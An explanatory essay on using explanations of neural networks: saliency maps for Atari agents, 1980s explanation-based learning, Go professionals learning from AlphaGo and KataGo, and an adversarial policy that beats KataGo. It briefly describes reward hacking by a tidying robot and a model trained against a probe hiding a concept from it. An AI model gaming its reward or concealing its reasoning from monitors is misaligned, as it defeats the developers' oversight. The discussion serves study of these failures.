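# Using explanations of machine learning models to discover new strategies and improve training

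## What a model explanation is and two ways to use one

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers can inspect every number inside it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. The field of interpretability studies this problem and produces explanations, which are accounts of why a model gives the outputs it does. People mostly want explanations for understanding or oversight, but they have at least two other uses. Some models have found methods of solving a problem that nobody taught them, and an explanation may help people learn those methods. Other models solve their problem badly, or for the wrong reasons, and developers can use an explanation in further training to change the model.

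### Networks and how they learn

Almost all the models discussed here are neural networks. A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (often one that turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The first list encodes the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last encodes the output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of clothing. The lists in between are called activations, one list per layer for each input.

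Training sets the weights in those sums. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad, and a procedure called backpropagation works backward from the error through the layers to find how much the loss L would change with each weight w. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this update over many examples is gradient descent. The update has no term for how the network gets its answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not distinguish between two internal features that lower the loss equally well. This is a problem when a classifier picks up a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the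 task. It is also why a network can learn a good method that its developers don't know.

Reinforcement learning leaves even more open, because there are no correct answers to copy. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation; in chess, this amounts to estimating who is winning. A badly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a robot rewarded for reducing visible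 clutter may put everything in the wrong cupboards.

In a board game, an agent can learn through self-play, playing against itself repeatedly and keeping whatever works against its current self. These programs usually add tree search. From the current position, the program tries candidate moves, then the opponent's replies, then answers to those replies, so the possible futures branch like a tree. There are far too many branches to follow, so the policy picks the promising ones and the value function scores the positions where the search stops. The program then plays the move whose branches came out best. The reason for a move may therefore lie partly in the network and partly in the search.

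### Kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap showing how much each pixel of an image contributed to the model's output, which is called its attribution. The simplest version uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a set of pictures for which it is known in advance what a good map would look like. They placed small images of clothes on photographic backgrounds and trained a network to name the garment. In one version, they added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that corresponded to the type of garment in up to 95% of the training pictures. If the heatmap is brightest in that corner instead of over the garment, the network has probably learned to rely on the square.

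A heatmap shows where, and leaves the viewer to guess what. Concept directions get closer to the "what". Suppose a network sorts photographs of birds, and someone wonders whether it registers the background. They average the activations for birds photographed over water, average those for birds over land, and subtract. The difference v is a direction in the space of activations along which "water background" varies. A probe is a small classifier that reads the concept from an activation z, and in the simplest case it computes

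q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

that is, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. A high score means water.

Building a probe requires someone to think of the concept first, but training a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and how to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few of them. People then look at which inputs make a feature active and name it. For example, a feature that is active on chest X-rays showing a pacemaker, and on hardly any others, would be named "pacemaker". Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to pick out misleading concepts automatically on a collection of real chest X-rays.

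Sometimes researchers can go further and reverse-engineer the algorithm a model uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models (networks that write text one word at a time). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95.

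One can also ask the model to write out its reasons. When asked how it added two numbers to get 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the 1.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The two explanations of the sum disagree. The written one is plausible, since it is clear and most readers would accept it, but it is not faithful, because it does not describe what the model computed. This distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg, who set it out in 2020. *Counterfactual Tests* might be run on either kind of explanation.

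A counterfactual test deliberately changes something to see what the model would have done differently. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) treats such tests as the proper way to judge faithfulness, ahead of readers' impressions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation more strictly, as a correct causal account of the computation behind the output that may be simplified but leaves out no critical causes.

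A model's account of how it produced an output can be wrong because nothing in training forces the account to match the computation. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without such examples to follow. Probes can also mislead, because a concept may be readable in a model's activations even when the output does not depend on it. Fel and colleagues distinguish reliance, what a model bases its output on, from expression, what its activations or outputs contain. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent the applicant's gender and still give the same score when only the gender changes.

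An intervention can settle or at least narrow such questions. The researcher changes only the factor the explanation identifies and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. That factor can be part of the input. When Dembinsky and colleagues assigned the coloured squares at random in the test pictures, networks that had trained with a strong link between square and garment lost accuracy, which showed that they had been using the square. Researchers can also change an activation. Claude seemed to use "Texas" as an intermediate step when naming the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When Anthropic replaced the Texas concept with California inside the network, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If Claude had memorized the answer to the whole question, the replacement should not have had this effect.

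Passing one such test does not make an explanation complete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. A cruder check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that some methods give the same explanation after this change, so they cannot be explaining the network. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so each test is a proxy that relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can differ between tasks and models. It seems safest to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

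### Reading out and feeding back

Reading out means taking a strategy from a model so that a person or another model can learn it. For example, researchers extracted chess concepts from the self-taught program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. An unfaithful explanation can be useful here, because a player who misunderstands why a program made a move may still learn an idea that wins games. In that case, the claim that the idea came from the program would be false. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the learner improved and that the explanation was true of the model.

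Feeding back means using the explanation to change how a model trains. The most direct route is through the data: if the heatmap is bright in the corner, train on pictures with the corner and background cut away. An explanation can also become a penalty, an extra term in the loss,

total loss = task loss + λ · ω

where ω measures how far the model breaks some rule about its explanation and λ sets how much that counts. In reinforcement learning the same idea becomes a reward, for instance when a probe reads signs of cheating in an agent's activations and the training program subtracts points. Or the explanation can decide where to practise. If it singles out the moment at which a game was lost, the agent can start again from that moment and play it many times.

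The rule behind a penalty or reward can concern which concepts a model relies on or what it expresses in its output, and confusing the two can do damage. For example, a model should keep harmful content out of its answers, but it has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it. A rule that removed the concept of harm from its activations could take away its ability to refuse.

Faithfulness matters more here than in reading out, because training now optimizes the explanation itself. Gradient descent may lower the penalty by changing the explanation while barely changing the decision. Dembinsky and colleagues found something like this with attribution penalties, which improved the heatmaps' agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on pictures of the garment alone raised accuracy more, by up to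 4.8 points on average. Probes carry a similar risk, because a model trained against one may keep the concept in a form the probe no longer detects.

### Explanation-based learning in the 1980s

The idea of learning from explanations predates these networks. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, trace it to a planning program of 1972 and credit its revival to three researchers who built separate systems in the early 1980s. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave it a general form. Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples had in common. Explanation-based programs instead used known rules to explain why a single solved example counted as a solution, then generalised the explanation.

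Their main illustration is deciding when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with a definition that says x can safely go on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. It has one example, a red box on a blue end table, where the box has volume 1 and density 0.1. It also has a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject. These say that weight is volume times density, that an end table weighs 5 by default, and that the object with the smaller weight is the lighter one. The learned rule must use only properties that are easy to check, such as volume. Without this requirement, the program could return the original definition.

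The first step is a proof. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the table weighs 5, 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The colours play no part in the proof, so they drop out. In the second step the program works backward through the proof and asks at each point what would have been enough for it to go through. The result is a general rule:

if volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and y is an end table, then x can safely go on y

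The rule replaces the box's own numbers with variables but keeps the 5, because it belongs to end tables in general. A program that compared examples would have had to try a vast number of simpler features before it tried multiplying density by volume. The rule is narrower than the definition because it covers only end tables, and only the case where x is lighter.

Mitchell and colleagues accept the objection that the program has learned nothing new, since the rule already followed from what it had, but they call it somewhat misleading. The best strategy in chess follows from the rules of chess, but knowing the rules does not give anyone that strategy. DeJong and Mooney add a version closer to reading out, in which the program watches an expert solve a problem and explains the expert's steps. They argue that understanding someone else's solution is far easier than finding one.

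All of this depends on the domain theory. DeJong and Mooney describe a program that counts an object as liftable if it has a handle, a rule it takes from suitcases. It would therefore accept a small pail with a suitcase handle over the top as a cup, although the hand lifting the pail would get in the way of drinking. The program can prove that the pail is a cup because its theory is only approximately true. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a complete theory is unrealistic for most real tasks, citing the weather and the stock market, and that the complete theory of chess is far too slow to use.

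A neural network has no domain theory. It stores what it has learned in weights, which are not statements that a program can use to build a proof. An explanation in the 1980s sense was a deduction about boxes and tables, and it was only as reliable as the rules it was derived from. An explanation of a network is a hypothesis about the network, so it has to be tested with interventions.

In the early 1990s, Mitchell and Thrun tried a compromise in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, where neural networks learned the domain theory. The networks learned to predict the effects of each action of a simulated robot. To explain an episode, the program ran these predictions over it and computed derivatives, which show how the final reward depends on each feature of the earlier situations. It then trained the robot's value function to fit both the rewards and these derivatives,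 giving less weight to the derivatives where the predictions had been inaccurate. The robot needed fewer episodes than ordinary reinforcement learning when the predictions were good, and did about as well as a robot with no explanations when they were poorest.

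## How heatmaps revealed strategies in Atari games, and a test of the readings

Much of the early work on explaining agents used games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and earns points for every brick the ball breaks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. Once the ball is through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking brick after brick without coming back to the paddle. Nobody programmed this strategy, and researchers had noticed it by 2015. They turned to heatmaps to find out what on the screen leads an agent to tunnel, which can't be learned just by watching it play.

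### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their heatmaps by spoiling a small part of the picture and measuring how much the agent's output changed. This is perturbation saliency. Their agents had a policy and a value function in the same network, plus a memory that carried information over from earlier frames. For a single frame I, the procedure starts by picking a point (i, j) and blurring the image around it:

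I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 away from it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result I′ is blurry near the point and sharp elsewhere. The next step is to run the network on both versions and compare the scores it gives to the possible actions:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

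The squared double bars mean squaring the change in each action's score and adding up the squares. If three actions had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the blur changed them to 1, 1 and 2, the saliency at that point would be ½ × (1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, enlarged the resulting grid and laid it over video of the game. They made a separate map for the value function by using the value estimate instead of the action scores.

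They chose a blur because it makes an object's position uncertain without adding anything new to the screen. An older method covers each patch with a grey square, but the network may react to the square's edges and colour.

In Breakout, the value map was fairly inactive until the far left of the wall lit up within a single frame. It stayed bright for the next 70 frames. The researchers had expected possible tunnel locations to be salient from early in the game, and they described the sudden change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not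 even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way.

That conclusion may be right, but the map is weak evidence for it. The procedure blurs only the current frame, and the network's memory still holds the earlier ones. If the network had already predicted the ball's path, the ball could look unimportant on the map even if it mattered a great deal.

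Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew what the heatmaps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. An agent could do this by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. After training, all the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart from their play. The heatmaps differed clearly in all three games, with bright hint pixels only for the agents whose hints were useful.

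They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, a control agent and one that read the hints. Without heatmaps, 11 students picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy and 15 picked the agent that read the hints. With heatmaps, 18 picked the control agent and 8 picked the other. So the method can find a patch of screen that an agent depends on, and the maps can help people who aren't experts. But finding which pixels an agent uses is much easier than finding out what it intends, such as whether it has entered a tunneling mode.

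The maps also helped find faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts, some half-trained agents seemed to follow the changing look of the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward and find that the agent got zero when a ghost caught it, so the reward didn't directly penalize being caught. They left the use of such findings in training to future work.

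### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that leaves the picture alone. Their agents were deep Q-networks, or DQNs, which take the last four frames and predict the long-term reward of each possible action. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of the best action and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

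R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and z_ij is how much neuron i in the layer below contributed to j. Suppose j has relevance 6 and got two thirds of its input from one neuron and one third from another. It then passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score being explained.

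At the bottom layer, a rule like this assigns no relevance to black pixels, because their value is zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used another rule there, which distributes relevance according to the squared weights and ignores brightness. This matters for Breakout, where a tunnel is a gap left by missing bricks. The gap consists of black pixels, so it would never light up in the heatmap under the ordinary rule.

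They then followed the heatmaps through training. They saved 200 versions of a network as it learned and ran the same 500 recorded game states through each of them, so that any change in the maps had to come from the weights. For every object they computed

r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

which is above 1 when the object gets more relevance per pixel than the frame as a whole. They did this for six separate training runs. The ball became relevant first and the paddle a little later. After roughly 40 rounds of training the networks tried to build tunnels, and relevance on the tunnel area rose until about the 80th round, then levelled off. A smaller network, which had only one layer after the layers that process the image, picked up the ball and paddle quickly but never gave the tunnel much relevance. It also played worse than people do.

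The timing fits the idea that the networks came to value tunnels. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues also made gradient maps of the same six networks, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, and these did not respond to the tunnel area at any stage. They think this favours relevance propagation, whose maps line up better with the objects in the game. It could also be a warning, because the two methods measure somewhat different things, and a map can match what the viewer expected to see and still be inaccurate. They also found that if a fully trained agent lost the ball late in the game with its paddle at the edge of the screen, it never pressed the button to launch a new one, and the game stalled until a random action restarted it.

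Their Video Pinball agent found a strategy that its developers did not expect. It steered the ball by nudging the table instead of using the two flippers, as a player is supposed to, and always stopped short of the "tilt" penalty that the game imposes for nudging too often. It first sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left side and bounced it through a scoring passage there indefinitely. A real machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, so the strategy depends on how the Atari version handles nudging.

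As before, only part of this is visible in play. Anyone can see the nudging, but the agent's use of the icons is inferred from the heatmaps. These gave no relevance to the flippers, and immediately after the fourth pass, relevance moved from a row of icons at the bottom of the screen to the left passage. Lapuschkin and colleagues inferred that the agent was using the icons to keep count. This is a good hypothesis, and one could test it by changing the icons mid-game and seeing whether the agent switches sides early. They defend heatmaps as practical because a single game with a heatmap is enough to suggest that the agent ignores the flippers, while someone without a heatmap would have to watch many more games. That seems fair if the heatmap is the starting point of the inquiry. In the same paper, they did test their reading that an image classifier relied on a caption in horse photographs,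 by adding and removing the caption.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked how often researchers ran such tests on agents. They looked at 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 11 that used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. All 46 claims in these papers were based on reading bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

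Other claims were hard to imagine testing. One paper said that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another said that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when close to its goal. Eight of the claims, including the tunneling mode and the Pong reading, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and Atrey and colleagues list none of them as tested.

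To make the claims testable, they proposed stating each one in a fixed form: if a set of objects is salient, then the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. They also argued that blurring pixels is the wrong way to test such a claim, because the game never produces a half-blurred frame and the network's response to one may mean little. They used ToyBox, a rebuilt version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state directly and then draws a normal picture of the edited state. They trained A2C agents, which learn a policy and a value function together, and made three kinds of map for each edited state, including the blur maps.

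For Breakout, the researchers tested the claim that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and move the paddle to hit the ball towards it. They began with a frame in which the tunnel was brightly salient. If the agent's recognition of the tunnel caused the brightness, the brightness should have followed the tunnel wherever they put it. They reflected the brick pattern from left to right, then reflected the ball and paddle too, and in other tests slid the whole wall sideways. The brightness did not follow the tunnel, and it faded when the wall moved left and grew when the wall moved right. Since the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still wasn't preserved. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the tunnel itself did not explain it.

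This result doesn't affect the observation that agents tunnel, which never depended on a heatmap. It counts against the further claim that the network represents tunnels and aims for them. An agent could dig tunnels without doing either. Atrey and colleagues' list includes a guess by Nikulin and colleagues, also from 2019, that one of their Breakout agents has no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". An agent that always digs in the same corner could also do so through a habit tied to that corner.

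The experiment has limits too. It measured where the heatmap was bright, but not whether the agent still sent the ball towards the relocated tunnel. The network might also represent tunnels well, but only where the agent usually digs them, in which case the reflected game would be unfamiliar to the network.

Their other two tests used Amidar, a maze game somewhat like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorised path. They reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent received less reward in all four cases, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The heatmaps hardly changed. In the maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change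 in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for the four cases.

This arguably gives the heatmaps partial support, since the display was salient and changing it hurt the agent's performance. But the maps did not indicate which kinds of changes would do the most harm, so they could not show how the agent was using the score.

The last test was about enemies. People watching the Amidar maps thought enemies got brighter as they came closer to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of recorded play. They found no consistent relation in the object-based maps and a weak one in the expected direction in the blur maps, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther themselves, the weak relation mostly disappeared,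 so distance did not seem to be its cause.

### Checks on the maps, and later work

While Atrey and colleagues tested what people concluded from heatmaps, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested the maps themselves in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They used five methods to produce maps for DQN agents on four games, then checked whether the maps changed as they randomised the network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. The blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. This happened because the formula for S adds up the changes in every action's score, so it registers any general disturbance in the output. When Huber and colleagues counted only the action that the agent chose, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

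They also hid the whole screen and uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels each map ranked as most important, to see how quickly the agent's output recovered. No method did well in every version of this test. Maps made by covering patches in black did well if the test also hid the screen in black, but badly if it used random noise. Random heatmaps beat all five methods at finding the pixels that mattered to the choice of action in two of the four games when the test used noise, until the researchers changed how they made the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, lists the size of the altered patches and what replaces them among the choices that affect the results of such tests.

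Another check is to compare an agent's heatmaps with where people look. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which the two became more alike as agents learned. This similarity is only weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, because an agent could look at the same things as a person and use them differently.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) came closest to replying to Atrey and colleagues, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They accepted the criticism and tried to build a better procedure. They added up the saliency over each object, averaged it over a fixed set of frames, compared many agents, and then changed the game to see whether the agents behaved as the maps predicted. In Breakout, DQN agents and a variant called QR-DQN ended training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared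 with about 20% for A2C and another type, PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at points in training, while A2C and PPO played much as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of them. Since QR-DQN normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO, the game score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

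This is better evidence than an interpretation of a heatmap alone, because the prediction could have failed. It also complicates the argument about the tunnel, because A2C agents in this later study relied little on the look of the bricks, while DQN agents relied on it heavily. Atrey and colleagues tested A2C agents and Lapuschkin and colleagues studied DQN agents, so a result for one type may not apply to the other. Changing the colour of the bricks shows that an agent depends on them, but not whether it has any notion of a gap in them.

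Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' saliency maps still showed some weight on that ball. The agents' behaviour confirmed this, since in trials where an agent could play only one of the two balls, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

Some researchers now also use saliency during training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of an agent's value function with respect to the image, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The masked images then guide what the network learns to represent, so an error in the saliency map can affect the agent itself. Gradient maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues' networks showed no sign of the tunnel, and if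 a mask similarly hid something important, training would steer the agent away from learning about it.

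## What Go professionals learned from watching AI play

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go players had no heatmaps or other tools for looking inside AlphaGo, so they had to guess the reasons for its moves.

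### Move 37 and the corner sequences

AlphaGo's most famous move is the 37th of the second game, a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down. David Silver and Marc Lanctot, who both worked at DeepMind at the time, describe the moment in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Silver, who was in Seoul for the match, recalls that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lanctot was watching in London, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games to a group. Baker paused, then tried to work out what the move was for, and the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

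Silver says the move won the game and that players now consider it reasonable. This one example showed that a fifth-line shoulder hit can work, but players still had to find out when and why.

Professionals also learned from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that trained by self-play without human games. Go players have standard corner sequences, called joseki, which they have refined over centuries. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero discovered the human joseki during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them for sequences that people didn't know. Professionals studied the new sequences, and many of these became standard in top-level play. The rediscovery is good evidence that the human joseki were sensible, since the program had no games to copy them from. That it later dropped some is weaker evidence that those were bad, because self-play only tests what works against the program itself.

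### What changed in professional play

Silver's account explains where the new openings came from, but not whether players got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for an answer in 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. To score a move, they gave the position to KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, and had it choose a move of its own. The score was

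decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's move. If these were 52% and 49%, the player scored 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that made it different from every earlier game in the database. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 20 scored 40.

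Decision quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years, which the researchers hadn't expected, and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been drifting down, because it is harder to play something new as the database grows, but it jumped at about the same time. After adjusting for the player and the move number, Shin and colleagues found that ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points each. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates the gain adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who hasn't improved.

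The first new move of a game improved more, by about 1.1 points. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted players to explore, which may have made them better, though they leave the causal question open. Their figures could also mean only that new moves nearly caught up with other moves. The first new move was about 0.6 points worse than other moves before AI and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

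### Seeing the moves or seeing the evaluations

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) divides the events of 2016 and 2017 into two changes, while the 2023 study treats them as one. For the first 19 months after Lee's defeat, players could see AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations. In October 2017, the open-source program Leela Zero came out, and players could run it themselves. For any position, it showed candidate moves, the estimated win rate for each, and the likely continuation of the game.

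The researchers scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They compared the win rate after each player's move with the win rate after Leela Zero's choice, and found an average gap of 3.5 percentage points. The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed clearly after Leela Zero was released. All of the improvement was in each player's first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement, perhaps because positions by then differ too much from game to game.

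Something else might have improved play at the same time, so the researchers also compared players with and without access to AI. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players could rarely use these programs. Players in the military improved significantly in only one month, while the others improved after Leela Zero came out. This makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation. However, the soldiers could play at most about one tournament a month and had little time to study Go in any form, so access to AI was not the only difference between the groups.

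Shin and colleagues conclude from the 2021 data that players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. The term "reasoning" somewhat overstates what players saw, which was win rates and expected continuations. These come from the program's own search, so there is little reason to doubt that they are faithful. But they don't include any general idea that a player could apply in another game. Researchers later tried to supply such ideas in chess by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's activations.

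Leela Zero gave players many more moves to study, as well as win rates. Previously, they had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games. Now they could enter any position from their own games and get an answer immediately. The essayist Karlsson points out that this direct access let them learn from a massive amount of input. The additional moves might have helped them even without the win rates. Neither study could separate the two effects, because neither included a group of players whose program showed only its moves.

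The players had trained with Leela Zero, and their moves were scored with it too, so part of the narrowing could come from picking up its style rather than from playing better. The 2023 study found a similar improvement when it used KataGo for the scoring, which eases this concern but doesn't remove it, because KataGo was trained in much the same way.

### Did players just memorise?

In the 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. They also found improvement up to move 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players' replies just after an opponent departed from KataGo's line, when a memorised sequence should be useless, had improved too.

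To test whether the jump in novelty came from copying AI, researchers added 600,000 AI-generated moves to the database as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory. A player who copied one of these sequences would then no longer get credit for a new move. The jump in novelty hardly changed even with these moves included.

I'd be wrong to call memorisation dead on this evidence, one might say, and the tests do leave it some room.

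A player could copy a good move that wasn't KataGo's first choice. A position can also be new as a whole while one corner of it is entirely familiar.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that in the second game he followed a corner sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, this took about five minutes, and professionals know the pattern as the "AlphaGo joseki". Shin's recall of the sequence makes the assumption that nobody can rely on memory after move 20 look too strong.

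He won the match 2–1, but not from memory. He lost the first game after struggling to answer an unfamiliar approach move, and won the second by cutting a large group in two with his 102nd move, in a fight he had to work out at the board. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the commentator and Go professional Park Jung-sang, who thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI. This is one expert's opinion, but it agrees with the move data.

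### A losing player that beats KataGo

Professionals studied AlphaGo and Leela Zero because these programs were stronger than they were, but people can also learn from a program that plays badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, an agent trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

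The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

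The adversary's strategy is to build a small group of stones and lure KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture.

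Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

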